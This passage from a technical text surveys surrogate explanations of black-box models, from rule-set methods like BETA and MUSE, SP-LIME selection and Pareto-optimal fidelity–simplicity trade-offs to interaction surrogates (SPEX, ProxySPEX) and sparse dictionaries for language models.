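A collection of anchors leaves some people without a rule and gives others conflicting rules. A global surrogate made of rules should cover nearly everyone, give each person a single reason and stay short. *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju and Caruana, 2017) combines these aims in one objective for a method called BETA. *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) develops the method further under the name MUSE.

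Both methods produce two-level rule sets, in which an outer condition picks out a group and inner rules describe what $f$ does within it. For the loan model, the outer condition "self-employed" might contain the inner rule "if income fell last year, refuse". If several rules apply to an input, the surrogate uses the one that agrees with $f$ most often. If none applies, it returns the most common output among the inputs that no rule covers.

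The objective is a weighted sum of five terms, each of which the method tries to make as large as possible:

- a constant minus the number of conditions in all the rules;
- a constant minus the number of features that outer conditions share with inner ones;
- a constant minus the overlap, which counts the inputs that each pair of rules has in common;
- the number of inputs that at least one rule covers;
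- a constant minus the disagreement, which counts, for each rule, the covered inputs where $f$ gives a different output.

The constants keep every term from going below zero. There are also hard limits, which in the MUSE experiments were 20 rules, seven conditions per inner or outer part and five distinct outer conditions. Disagreement only approximates the fidelity error, because an input on which two rules are both wrong counts twice and an input that gets the wrong default output doesn't count, although the coverage term penalises leaving it uncovered.

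The candidate conditions come from a standard algorithm that lists combinations true of at least 1% of the data. A condition that only 0.5% of applicants meet, such as a recent bankruptcy, is therefore never a candidate, even if it determines $f$'s output. *Diverse Rule Sets* (2020) criticises this restriction to frequent rules and samples candidates instead. Even with the restriction, 100 outer conditions, 100 inner conditions and two outputs give 20,000 candidate rules and more than $10^{67}$ possible sets of 20 rules.

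BETA and MUSE search these sets with a local search by Lee, Mirrokni and colleagues (2009), in *Non-monotone Submodular Maximization under Matroid and Knapsack Constraints*:

1. Start with the single best rule.
2. Delete a rule if that improves the objective, or add one, removing up to $k$ others to make room, where $k$ is the number of limits. Accept only changes that improve the objective by at least a tiny fixed percentage, which keeps the number of steps polynomial.
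3. When no change helps, save the set, remove its rules from the candidates and start again. Do this $k+1$ times in total and return the best set.

With 20,000 candidates, 20 rules in the set and $k = 3$, each step has up to 27 million exchanges to consider.

Exact search can find some rule sets instead. *Computing Optimal Decision Sets with SAT* (2020) minimises their total size. *A Scalable Two Stage Approach to Computing Optimal Decision Sets* (Ignatiev, Lam and colleagues, 2021) handles larger problems by first listing candidate rules and then solving a covering problem to choose among them.

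### Diminishing returns

The guarantee for this local search depends on a property called submodularity, which means diminishing returns. A function $F$ that scores sets is submodular if a new item $e$ adds at least as much to a small set $S$ as to any larger set $T$ that contains $S$:

$$F(S \cup \{e\}) - F(S) \;\ge\; F(T \cup \{e\}) - F(T).$$

Coverage has diminishing returns, because a new rule covers fewer new inputs when other rules already cover some of them. Coverage is also monotone, meaning that adding a rule never lowers it. BETA's full objective is not monotone, because each extra rule adds conditions and may add overlap.

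The guarantees also depend on the limits placed on the chosen set. Several apply when the permitted sets form a matroid. This means that every subset of a permitted set is also permitted, and that if one permitted set is larger than another, some item found only in the larger can be added to the smaller without breaking the limit. A limit of 20 rules forms a matroid. *Constrained Submodular Maximization via Greedy Local Search* (2017) reviews the results for monotone functions, and Lee and colleagues proved the guarantee for functions whose value can fall when an item is added.

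| Score (submodular, never negative) | Limit | Method | Guaranteed share of the best score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monotone | At most $B$ items | Greedy | $1 - 1/e$, about 63% |
| Monotone | One matroid | Local search | 50% |
| May fall | One matroid | Local search of Lee and colleagues | Just under 25% |
| May fall | Three matroids | Local search of Lee and colleagues | Just under 19% |

Lakkaraju and colleagues claim the last of these guarantees, rounded to one fifth, but their problem does not meet its conditions because the limit on outer conditions is not a matroid. For example, a limit of five allows a set of five rules with five different outer conditions, and also a set of six rules that all share a sixth. In a matroid, at least one rule from the larger set could be added to the smaller set without breaking the limit, but here adding any of them brings the number of outer conditions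 to six.

The term for shared features isn't submodular either. Suppose the set contains the rule "if the patient exercises: if a smoker, depressed". Adding a rule with the outer condition "smoker" incurs a penalty because smoking then appears at both levels. A second rule with that outer condition doesn't incur the penalty again, so the penalty for adding a rule can fall as the set grows, which is the opposite of diminishing returns.

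Even a valid guarantee of one fifth of the maximum score would mean little, because the score includes large constants. With 33,000 inputs and 100 candidates at each level, the constant in the overlap term alone is $3.3 \times 10^{12}$. A set with no rules gets the full value of every term except coverage, which is worth at most 33,000. If the weights are equal, the empty set therefore scores within about one part in a hundred million of the maximum. The local search may still work well, but the evidence for that has to come from experiments.

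In the main experiments, BETA and MUSE approximated a five-layer neural network trained to diagnose depression from 33,000 health records. With ten conditions per rule on average, BETA agreed with the network on about 85% of patients according to the 2017 paper, and MUSE on about 80% according to the 2019 paper. The other methods needed at least 20 conditions per rule to do as well, though even ten is a lot to read.

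Both papers report the same study with 33 participants, who answered five questions such as whether a 65-year-old woman was certain to be classified as healthy. With BETA's rules, they were right 94.5% of the time and took 160 seconds on average, compared with 89.2% and 231 seconds for an earlier kind of decision set, and 83.7% and 369 seconds for an ordered rule list. Another 11 participants saw rule sets whose outer conditions used the features in the question, and they were right 98.3% of the time and took 78 seconds. The correct answers came from the rules themselves, so the study measured how well people read the surrogate. It did not test whether they could predict the black-box model, as the study of anchors did.

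### Choosing which explanations to show

Another way to describe the whole model is to show a few local explanations. In their 2016 paper, Ribeiro and colleagues assume a user willing to read $B$ of them and choose which ones with a method called SP-LIME. It first runs LIME on many inputs. Feature $j$ then gets an importance $I_j$, equal for text to the square root of the sum of its absolute weights over all the explanations. The score of a selection $V$ is the total importance of the features that appear in it:

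$$c(V) = \sum_j I_j \cdot \mathbb{1}\bigl[\text{feature } j \text{ has non-zero weight in some explanation in } V\bigr].$$

Finding the best selection is NP-hard, so SP-LIME builds one greedily, adding whichever explanation raises the score most. Suppose $B = 2$, six features are equally important, and three explanations use the features {a, b, c}, {d, e, f} and {a, b, d, e}. Greedy selection takes the third because it covers four features. Either of the others then adds only one more, c or f, for a total of five. The first and second together cover all six.

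The score that the greedy method maximizes is monotone and submodular, so the method is guaranteed to reach at least $1 - (1 - 1/B)^B$ of the best score. The proof is the one for forward selection with a submodularity ratio of 1. The guaranteed share is 75% for $B = 2$ and 65% for $B = 10$, and it never falls below $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%. In the example, the greedy method reaches 83%. Feige proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than $1 - 1/e$ for every $B$ unless P equals NP. The analyst doesn't need the guarantee for $B = 2$, because she can check all 499,500 pairs of the 1,000 explanations. For $B = 10$ there are about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ selections, which is too many to check.

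In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues tested SP-LIME with online workers who had no expertise in machine learning. The workers compared two classifiers that separated texts on Christianity from texts on atheism. One relied on quirks of the dataset and had the higher test accuracy (94.0% against 88.6%), but was worse on new web pages (57.3% against 69.0%). Each worker saw six explanations, and workers were much better at picking the classifier that generalised when SP-LIME chose the explanations than when they were chosen at random. In a second test, workers marked words that the classifier that relied on quirks should ignore. Retraining it without those words improved its accuracy on the new pages, and the improvement was larger when SP-LIME chose the explanations.

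SP-LIME can give unfaithful explanations a high score because it counts a feature as covered even if its weight is tiny or the surrogate containing it fits badly. Lakkaraju and Caruana also object that users can't tell which explanation applies to a new input. Anchors avoid the second problem because each includes the conditions under which it applies. Ribeiro and colleagues adapted the selection to anchors, scoring the share of inputs covered instead of the features. For boosted trees on the rearrest data, a random anchor covered 4.8% of inputs on average, while ten chosen greedily covered about half.

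*ExplainReduce* (2025) accounts for fidelity when selecting explanations. It chooses $k$ local surrogates to stand in for the whole model and scores them with equal weight on coverage and on the proportion by which they reduce a baseline loss. Both parts are monotone and submodular, so greedy selection still achieves at least 63% of the best possible combined score. As with forward selection, this guarantee does not bound the remaining loss.

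The guarantee weakens further when coverage is estimated from a sample. *GnnXemplar* (2025), which explains graph neural networks through representative nodes and plain-language rules, analyzes this case. If every estimate is within $\theta$ of the truth, greedy selection reaches an estimated coverage of at least $(1 - 1/e)(C - \theta)$, where $C$ is the best possible true coverage. The true coverage of the selected set may be up to $\theta$ lower than its estimate. With $\theta = 0.05$ and $C = 90\%$, the guaranteed true coverage falls from 57% to about 49%.

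## Setting the trade-off between fidelity and simplicity

The fitting methods for linear models, trees and rules all need a budget or a penalty weight. Analysts rarely know the right value in advance, so they usually fit surrogates of several sizes and compare their errors.

### Tracing error against complexity

For a linear surrogate, one run of forward selection gives a support of every size up to the budget. Iterative hard thresholding and mixed-integer programming need a separate run for each $K$. For trees, the standard tool is cost-complexity pruning, which *SynthTree* (2024) uses as one of its two ways to choose a tree's size. The other is to cross-validate the depth. Pruning starts from a large tree and repeatedly collapses its weakest link. According to *Learning accurate and interpretable tree-based models* (2024), this is the node with the lowest value of

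$$\frac{\text{error if the node becomes a leaf} - \text{error of its subtree}}{\text{leaves in its subtree} - 1}.$$

If replacing a leaf with a four-leaf subtree lowers the error by 0.03, the reduction is 0.01 for each of the three extra leaves. A two-leaf subtree that lowers the error by only 0.004 for its one extra leaf is therefore pruned first. Repeating this step produces a sequence of ever smaller trees, each with its own error.

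The loan example from the first section had errors of 0.20, 0.12, 0.09 and 0.08 with one to four features. The second feature reduces the error by 0.08, the third by 0.03 and the fourth by 0.01, so the curve flattens after three. *Cost-complexity pruning of random forests* (2017) describes a rule statisticians use to choose the stopping point, which selects the smallest tree whose cross-validated error is within one standard error of the lowest. This rule works poorly for surrogates because the standard error shrinks with more queries, so the selection can change even when the reader's needs haven't. If the squared errors have a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error is 0.03 with 100 queries, and the rule selects three features. With 5,000 queries, the standard error is 0.004, and the rule selects four.

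A fixed tolerance avoids this problem. *Regularized impurity reduction* (2022) shifts its trade-off weight towards simpler trees until accuracy on validation data would drop by more than 1%. In the loan example, a tolerance of 0.01 selects three features regardless of how many queries the analyst makes.

The choice of tuning method may matter more for surrogates than for prediction. Van der Linden and colleagues found that tuning the size of exact trees is essential for accuracy, but that the choice of method is not essential in most cases. The method can still affect the size of the resulting tree, and larger trees are harder for readers to understand.

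The analyst should measure the curve on fresh queries. *Right Labels, Wrong Reasons* (2026) plots fidelity against the number of features for three methods on five datasets. With few features, its lasso surrogates either found the most predictive feature or fell almost to chance level, depending on the penalty's strength. The curve for the paper's own method, FLEX, rises smoothly, but the paper tests FLEX on the inputs it was fitted to and the other two methods on new inputs, which favours FLEX. If fidelity falls as features are added, the cause is overfitting or a poor search, since the best surrogate with five features can never be worse than the best one with four.

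The curve doesn't measure how much a reader can take in, so the analyst should set that limit first. For a refused applicant, four reasons is a reasonable limit, since the CFPB considers more than four unlikely to help. For other readers, the analyst can show a few people surrogates of different sizes and ask them to predict $f$, as in the study of anchors. She should then trace the curve up to the limit instead of stopping at the first small gain, because a later feature may add much more fidelity than the one before it.

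### Surrogates that no penalty selects

Only the Pareto-optimal surrogates on such a curve are worth considering. A surrogate is Pareto-optimal if no other surrogate in the family is at least as good on both fidelity and simplicity and better on one of them. Suppose three Pareto-optimal surrogates have the following complexities and errors.

| Complexity | Error | Total at $\lambda = 0.03$ | Total at $\lambda = 0.0625$ | Total at $\lambda = 0.10$ |
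| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.3625 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.4075 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.3625 | 0.55 |

All three surrogates are Pareto-optimal, because each increase in complexity lowers the error. But no penalty weight $\lambda$ selects the middle one. It beats the simplest only if $0.22 + 3\lambda < 0.30 + \lambda$, which requires $\lambda < 0.04$, and it beats the most complex only if $0.22 + 3\lambda < 0.05 + 5\lambda$, which requires $\lambda > 0.085$. As $\lambda$ rises past 0.0625, the selected complexity drops from 5 to 1. A complexity budget of $K = 3$ does select the middle surrogate.

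On a plot of error against complexity, a straight line from the first point to the last passes through an error of 0.175 at complexity 3. The middle surrogate lies above this line, so minimizing a weighted sum of error and complexity can't select it. A weighted sum can reach only points on the lower edge of the convex hull, the shape a rubber band would make around all the points. *Homotopy based algorithms for ℓ0-regularized least-squares* (Soussen, Idier and colleagues, 2014) calls the sparse regression solutions that some weight can reach "supported" and notes that a budget on the number of features reaches the others too. A penalty that counts features can therefore miss solutions that a budget would find. The lasso instead penalizes the sum of absolute weights. Both this sum and the lasso's error are convex, so varying the penalty gives the same solutions as varying a limit on the sum.

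Such gaps occur in practice when features are useful only together. In the exclusive-or example from the section on trees, $f$ depends on two features, and a decoy feature agrees with $f$ on 70% of inputs. The best trees with two, three and four leaves have errors of 0.30, 0.25 and 0. The three-leaf tree is Pareto-optimal, but no penalty selects it, because the penalty per leaf would have to be below 0.05 for it to beat the two-leaf tree and above 0.25 for it to beat the four-leaf tree.

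A penalty is right to skip these surrogates only if each unit of complexity adds the same difficulty for the reader. In the table, going from complexity 1 to 3 removes 0.08 of the error, and going on to 5 removes another 0.17, so under that condition anyone who accepts the first increase should accept the second. For a reader who copes well with three features but badly with five, difficulty rises steeply, and a penalty on the cube of the complexity selects the middle surrogate. At a weight of 0.002, the totals for complexities 1, 3 and 5 are 0.302, 0.274 and 0.300.

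Budgets have a smaller flaw. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) states that every Pareto-optimal solution minimises one objective under some limit on the other, but that a minimiser under a limit may be only weakly optimal. For example, if a four-feature surrogate had the same error of 0.22 as the three-feature one, a solver with a budget of four features could return the larger surrogate. The analyst can fix this by asking for the smallest surrogate among those with the lowest error within the budget.

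Complexity is usually measured in whole numbers, so an analyst can find the whole Pareto set by solving once for each complexity budget. Solvers can share work between these runs. For example, *MOSS* (2025), a method for rule sets that trades accuracy against stability, solves for every value of a limit and reuses the constraints generated for the previous value. Dynamic programming can return a complete set directly, as *Optimal Recourse Summaries via Bi-Objective Decision Tree Learning* (2026) does for trees of limited depth, though its two objectives concern advice on how to reverse a decision. *Optimal Decision Tree Pruning Revisited* (2025) computed the lowest possible error for each number of pruned nodes and found datasets on which a standard pruning heuristic missed the best trade-off.

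### The whole set from a MaxSAT solver

*Synthesizing Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Models* (Torfah, Shah and colleagues, 2021) computes the Pareto set for surrogates of black-box models. The surrogates are decision diagrams, which are like decision trees except that branches can rejoin. Each diagram is scored on fidelity, measured on a sample of queries, and on explainability, which is higher when the diagram leaves more nodes unused and uses features that the user prefers.

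They express the search as a MaxSAT problem. A MaxSAT solver must satisfy every hard condition, and it maximises the total weight of the soft conditions it satisfies. Here the hard conditions define a valid diagram and determine its output on each sampled input. Each sampled input also has a soft condition, which is satisfied if the diagram agrees with $f$ on that input. Other soft conditions add weight for each unused node and each preferred feature.

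The solver therefore maximises a weighted sum, which on its own would miss unsupported diagrams. Torfah and colleagues get around this by also limiting the range of explainability and splitting that range each time they find a solution. With $\lambda = 0.05$, their algorithm would handle the three surrogates in the table like this:

1. With no limits, the totals are 0.35, 0.37 and 0.30, so the solver returns complexity 5.
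2. Among simpler surrogates, it returns complexity 1.
3. Between these two, it returns complexity 3. The algorithm keeps it because its error is lower than that of the simpler surrogate. Otherwise it would discard it as dominated.
4. The search continues in the remaining gaps, at complexities 2 and 4, until nothing is left to find.

The algorithm provably finds every Pareto-optimal pair of scores, so the set includes the best pair for any user who prefers higher scores on both measures, whatever weights she gives them. But it returns only one diagram per pair, so it can omit an equally good diagram with a different explanation.

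Torfah and colleagues tested it on a module that decides whether to trust an airplane's camera during taxiing, a neural network for bank loans, and another neural network that predicts whether a theorem prover will succeed. The diagrams had at most seven nodes. The table shows results for two sample sizes per model, and each time is for finding a single diagram.

| Model | Samples | Pareto-optimal diagrams | Median time | Longest time |
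| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Theorem prover | 338 | 4 | 1.1 s | 3.4 s |
| Theorem prover | 703 | 3 | 3.6 s | 18 s |
| Airplane | 333 | 7 | 5.7 s | 389 s |
| Airplane | 555 | 5 | 11 s | 617 s |
| Bank loan | 365 | 7 | 9.0 s | 388 s |
| Bank loan | 608 | 4 | 18 s | 1,299 s |

Seeing several diagrams was useful in the airplane example. The most accurate one that Torfah and colleagues show has a fidelity of 0.94 and an explainability of 0.71. Another has a fidelity 0.04 lower but an explainability of 0.89. This second diagram classifies the camera as reliable in the morning if the plane starts within 2.5 metres of the centreline, and at any time if it starts within 0.5 metres.

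The sample sizes come from a theorem about finite families. To find, with probability $1-\delta$, a surrogate whose fidelity is within $\varepsilon$ of the best in the family $G$, it is enough to have

$$m \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{|G|}{\delta} \quad\text{samples if some surrogate in } G \text{ matches } f \text{ exactly, and} \quad m \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2|G|}{\delta} \quad\text{otherwise.}$$

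Torfah and colleagues used the first formula, with $\varepsilon$ at 0.05 or 0.03. Its assumption that some diagram matches the model exactly is doubtful. The airplane module is a decision tree with more than 800 nodes, and the solver found no seven-node diagram with a fidelity of 1 on the sample, so none matches the module exactly. For $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the second formula requires about 14,000 samples instead of 333. The MaxSAT problem grows in proportion to the sample, so it would be about 42 times as large. The smaller samples also seem to have been too small, because the number of Pareto-optimal diagrams in the table changed for every model when the sample grew.

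For comparison, Torfah and colleagues ran MinDS, a tool that fits rule sets with a single combined objective, at 15 penalty weights. It found no counterpart to some of their diagrams. A penalty that skips unsupported surrogates could explain this, but the test doesn't isolate the cause, because rule sets are a different family from diagrams and other weights might have found more counterparts.

### Tree search with a local guarantee

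The MaxSAT approach becomes too slow when there are more features. Joshi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Locally Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Machine Learning Models*, accept a weaker guarantee in return for speed. Let $C(g)$ be the fidelity of a tree $g$ and $E(g)$ its explainability. The tree is locally Pareto-optimal for the slacks $\delta_c$ and $\delta_e$ if no tree $g'$ dominates it while staying within the window

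$$C(g') \le C(g) + \delta_c, \qquad E(g') \le E(g) + \delta_e.$$

Every Pareto-optimal tree passes this test, but so do some others, because the test rules out only small improvements. With $\delta_c = 0.02$, for example, a tree with a fidelity of 0.80 passes even if an equally simple tree reaches 0.85, provided that no dominating tree lies inside the window.

Their tool, ALPO, spends half its time limit looking for good candidates and the other half checking them. The first phase uses multi-objective Monte Carlo tree search, a method from reinforcement learning that treats building a decision tree as a game:

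1. Start with one blank node. Each move fills the first blank with either a feature, which creates new blanks below it, or an output.
2. Choose moves that have led to good trees so far, while still trying some new ones.
3. From a new position, make random moves until the tree is complete.
4. Score the tree on fidelity and explainability, and use both scores to update the estimates for the moves that led to it.

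The search keeps a tree only if no other tree it has found dominates it. The resulting list never gets worse as the search continues, so the analyst can stop at any time.

In the second phase, a SAT solver searches the window around each candidate for a tree that dominates it. If the solver finds one, that tree replaces the candidate and the check starts again. If the solver proves that there is none, the candidate is locally Pareto-optimal. Candidates still unresolved when time runs out stay in the output without a guarantee.

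Joshi and colleagues tested ALPO on neural networks trained on ten public datasets, on the airplane module and on several artificial models. Trees had at most five internal nodes. They compared it with the tool of Torfah and colleagues, restricted to trees, and gave both tools the same time limit on a laptop-class processor. They discuss four benchmarks in detail:

| Benchmark | Features | MaxSAT tool, 20 minutes | ALPO, 20 minutes |
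| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Airplane | 3 | Whole Pareto set | All but one of the first-phase trees Pareto-optimal |
| Balance Scale | 4 | Whole Pareto set | Close to the Pareto set |
| Car Evaluation | 6 | Nothing | At least four trees, two of them certified |
| Yeast | 8 | Nothing | At least four trees, two of them certified |

On the first two benchmarks together, tree search alone found eight of the twelve Pareto-optimal points. On the airplane model, the SAT phase then found a Pareto-optimal tree near the one candidate that was not Pareto-optimal. With a five-minute limit, ALPO returned fewer certified trees but always at least one. The MaxSAT tool returned only one tree outside the airplane benchmark, for Balance Scale.

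These results show that ALPO comes close to the global set on small problems. On Car Evaluation and Yeast, where a faster method is most needed, nobody has the global set to compare ALPO's results with.

The fidelity window was also narrow. Joshi and colleagues set $\delta_c$ to ten divided by the number of samples, so a certificate excludes only dominating trees that agree with $f$ on at most ten more sampled inputs. The SAT phase raised the airplane tree's fidelity from 0.916 to 0.918, a gain of one input out of roughly 435. Their sample size guarantees fidelity only to within 0.25, more than ten times the width of the window. Even a realistic standard error of about 0.014 at that sample size is much larger than the improvement. The SAT phase can therefore prove that a tree is slightly better on the sample when it may not be better on fresh inputs.

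On the other three benchmarks, all features had the same weight, so removing a node raised the score by only 1. An explainability window of 5 therefore covered every permitted tree size, and the guarantee for these benchmarks is local only in fidelity.

### Coverage as a third quantity

If every surrogate on the curve is either too inaccurate or too complex, the analyst can fit one that covers fewer inputs. In *Understanding surrogate explanations*, Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) consider coverage alongside fidelity and complexity. Coverage is the size of the region in which a surrogate should imitate $f$. They define this region as a sphere around the input $x$ and sample evenly inside it. The sphere's radius works much as LIME's kernel width does, but gives the region a sharp edge.

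In one experiment, logistic regressions with two features served as surrogates for a neural network with a curved decision boundary. As the radius of the region being approximated shrank, their accuracy rose and then levelled off. The weight of the first feature was positive for the largest region and negative for smaller ones, so the surrogates for these regions are not interchangeable.

They also fitted lasso surrogates to a classifier for diabetes data, using regions of several radii and a range of penalties. In smaller regions, the surrogates were generally more accurate at a given penalty and tended to need fewer features. Shrinking the region therefore let the analyst choose a more faithful surrogate of the same complexity or a simpler one that was equally faithful.

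Narrowing the region helps on average but not necessarily for a particular applicant. Suppose a global surrogate has an error of 0.05 on salaried applicants, who make up 80% of the population, and 0.25 on the self-employed. Its overall error is 0.09. The best surrogates of the same size for each group can't do worse on average, because the analyst could always use the global one for both. But if $f$ is complicated for the self-employed, their best surrogate might still have an error of 0.20. The trade-off for a self-employed applicant would then be worse than the global one, since a surrogate of the same size would have an error of 0.20 rather than 0.09.

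With a narrower region, the explanation applies to fewer people and gives less insight into how the model behaves in general. In the extreme case, $f$ refuses everyone in the region, and a surrogate that always outputs "refuse" has perfect fidelity with no features, but gives the applicant no reason for the refusal. Accuracy can be misleading in less extreme cases too. If $f$ refuses 98% of a region, the same surrogate is 98% accurate. Poyiadzi and colleagues report accuracy separately for the two outputs in several of their experiments, which exposes such a surrogate because it gets every approval wrong.

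Poyiadzi and colleagues recommend fitting surrogates over a range of radii instead of looking for one correct radius. To see which changes were noise, they fitted 500 surrogates at each radius, each on a different sample of 200 inputs. As the region grew, average accuracy fell and the surrogates varied slightly more. An analyst can plot accuracy and variation against radius to pick the largest region in which a surrogate of readable size is still accurate enough and has stable weights.

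*Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification* (Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues, 2024) turns this into an optimisation problem. Given an explanation and a minimum fidelity, the method uses queries to search for the largest cube around $x$ in which the explanation meets that minimum with high probability. As with anchors, the user fixes the required quality and the method maximises coverage. The analyst can then reuse the explanation for other applicants inside the cube and fit a new surrogate only for those outside it.

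## Surrogates for language models and network internals

The loan model had forty features, but a language model may read a prompt of several hundred words, and researchers often want to explain its internal workings as well as its outputs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that the methods for doing so all fit surrogates. In each method, a distribution of questions about the model serves as the input distribution, a set of admissible explanations serves as the model family, and a measure of how wrong the answers are serves as the fidelity error.

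The table shows how three such methods fit the objective from the first section.

| | Prompt surrogate | Sparse dictionary | Circuit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Family | Sums of interactions between parts of a prompt | Sums of feature directions | Subsets of the network's components |
| Fidelity | Variance explained over random maskings | Closeness of the reconstruction to the activation | Performance with all other components switched off |
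| Complexity | Number of interactions | Number of active features | Number of components or connections |
| Hard step | Finding the large interactions | Choosing the active features | Choosing the subset |
| Replacement | Specially designed queries, or boosted trees | One pass through a trained encoder | Greedy removal or gradient descent |

### Interactions between parts of a prompt

Suppose a model rates film reviews, and an analyst wants to know how it handles the phrase "never fails to impress". She can mask some of the words and query the model on the rest. Let the score be 0 if she masks both "never" and "fails", −1 if she keeps only one of them and +1 if she keeps both. Keeping either word raises the average score by 0.5, so a linear surrogate gives both words positive weights. The surrogate explains only 18% of the variance, because the score depends mostly on whether the two words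 appear together.

A surrogate can include such interactions as extra terms:

$$g(S) = \sum_{T \in \mathcal{K}} c_T\,(-1)^{|S \cap T|}.$$

Here $S$ is the set of parts the analyst keeps, $\mathcal{K}$ is the collection of interactions in the surrogate, and $c_T$ is the weight of the interaction between the parts in $T$. Each term changes sign when she masks or restores one of its parts. In the example, the term for "never" and "fails" together has a weight of 0.75 and explains the remaining 82% of the variance.

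If the analyst masks each part with probability one half, all $2^n$ possible terms are uncorrelated. This is the easy case of independent features again, with interactions in place of features, so the best surrogate with $k$ terms uses the $k$ largest weights. Finding them is difficult because a prompt of 500 words has about $2.6 \times 10^{11}$ interactions of up to five words, and methods that list every candidate have handled inputs of only about 20 parts.

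Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, avoid the list by assuming that only a few interactions matter and that each involves few parts. Their method adapts techniques from digital communication:

1. **Sort the interactions into bins.** Query the model on 256 maskings with a particular random structure. A Fourier transform of the outputs gives 256 sums, each of which adds up the weights of a different random group of interactions.
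2. **Look for bins with one large interaction.** If 100 interactions matter, each has a 68% chance of being the only one in its bin. Repeating step 1 with three independent groupings raises the chance that this happens at least once to about 97%.
3. **Identify the interaction.** Take the same 256 maskings and flip a chosen group of parts in each, masking those that were present and restoring those that were not. The bin's sum changes sign if the interaction contains an odd number of the flipped parts, so each flip gives one yes-or-no fact about it. An error-correcting code determines which groups to flip.
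4. **Subtract and repeat.** Remove the interaction from every bin that contains it. This may leave another interaction alone in its bin.

For a prompt of 500 words, 50 flips are enough to identify an interaction of up to five words. If the interaction has three words, the basic decoder can tolerate two wrong signs. The method needs 3 × 256 × 51 = 39,168 queries, out of roughly $3 \times 10^{150}$ possible maskings.

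Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on a small sentiment classifier and on the language model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. For the language model, $f$ measured how likely the model was to produce its original answer from the masked prompt. The table shows $R^2$, the share of the variance that each surrogate explained on random maskings.

| Prompt | Average number of terms in SPEX | $R^2$, SPEX | $R^2$, LIME |
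| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film review, 64–127 words | 118 | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| Film review, 256–511 words | 100 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Film review, 1,024–2,047 words | 82 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Question about a paragraph, 256–511 words | 57 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Question about several articles, 64–127 sentences | 73 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

A linear surrogate fitted without LIME's proximity weights did about as well as LIME, so SPEX's advantage seems to come from the interactions. But SPEX leaves between 13% and 52% of the variance unexplained in these tests, and nobody knows how much of that a better search could explain for long prompts. On shorter prompts, questions with 16 to 31 sentences, a regression on every interaction of up to three sentences reached an $R^2$ of 0.72, compared with 0.67 for SPEX. Some of this difference may be due to the number of terms, because the regression could use hundreds or thousands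 while SPEX used 96 on average.

These scores also describe how the model responds to badly damaged text. A random masking of a 500-word review keeps about 250 words and almost never fewer than 210 or more than 290. A high $R^2$ is therefore weak evidence about how the model would respond if someone changed two words.

In one case study, Kang and colleagues checked a SPEX explanation by editing the prompt. They used a variant of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track, so there is no reason to pull the lever. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered correctly only 11.8% of the time. SPEX gave negative weights to many words in the prompt's last sentence, a warning that pulling the lever may cause physical strain. Removing this sentence raised accuracy to 20.8%, although the warning should have made the correct answer more obvious.

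### Fewer queries through boosted trees

Querying a large model tens of thousands of times takes a lot of compute. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reaches the same $R^2$ with about a tenth as many queries. It relies on a second assumption, that when a group of inputs interacts strongly, smaller groups within it tend to as well. For example, if "never", "fails" and "impress" interact strongly, then "never" and "fails" probably do too.

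To test this, they took the largest interactions for 20 film reviews and 20 captioned images and removed one part at a time from each interaction. In more than 80% of cases, what remained was also among the largest interactions. They obtained these interactions by running SPEX until its $R^2$ exceeded 0.9, so the test is weaker evidence about prompts for which no sparse surrogate fits that well.

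ProxySPEX works in four steps:

1. Query the model on random maskings.
2. Fit gradient-boosted trees to the outputs. These are small trees that the algorithm adds one at a time, each correcting the errors of the previous ones.
3. Calculate the weights of all the interactions in the trees, which a fast algorithm can do exactly.
4. Keep the largest weights, and refit them to the queries if that improves the fit in cross-validation.

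Boosted trees suit this assumption because they grow greedily. A tree can split on "never" because the word matters on its own, and then split on "fails" in the branch below. The exclusive-or example from the section on trees has no useful first split, since neither feature has any effect alone. Butler and colleagues found the same weakness in a simulation, where boosted trees did poorly with ten random five-part interactions and no smaller ones.

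On four datasets, ProxySPEX was about 15% to 25% more faithful than a lasso surrogate without interactions. It was about three times as fast as SPEX on the small sentiment classifier and five times as fast on a larger image-and-text model. These speedups were smaller than the reduction in queries because fitting the trees also takes time.

About 200 interactions retained nearly all of the trees' fidelity, but that is far too many to read. Butler and colleagues also acknowledge that interactions are harder to interpret than weights for single features. An analyst can still use the surrogate to answer specific questions, such as which ten words would change the output most if removed. The surrogate has few enough terms for an integer program to solve this quickly. The answer is optimal for the surrogate, but not necessarily for the model.

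### Sparse dictionaries of activations

An activation is the list of numbers that a layer of a network computes for a given piece of text. In GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, this list has 768 numbers for each token (a word or part of a word). Many interpretability researchers think that networks represent far more features than this, each as a direction in the space of activations, with only a few active at once. Finding these features means solving

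$$\min_{D,\,s_1,\dots,s_m} \; \sum_{i=1}^{m} \Bigl(\lVert x_i - D s_i \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert s_i \rVert_0\Bigr).$$

Here $x_i$ is an activation, the columns of the dictionary $D$ are the feature directions, and the code $s_i$ lists how strongly each feature is active. The objective is the reconstruction error plus a penalty for each active feature. Unlike surrogates for a black box, this one requires access to the model's internals.

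Even if the dictionary is known, finding the best code for a single activation is a sparse regression problem, with the activation as the target and the dictionary's columns as the candidate features. This problem is NP-hard in general. In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) trained a dictionary of 16,896 features for GPT-2 Small, with about 36 active per token. There are more than $10^{110}$ ways to choose 36 of these features for each token, and the training data had 406 million tokens.

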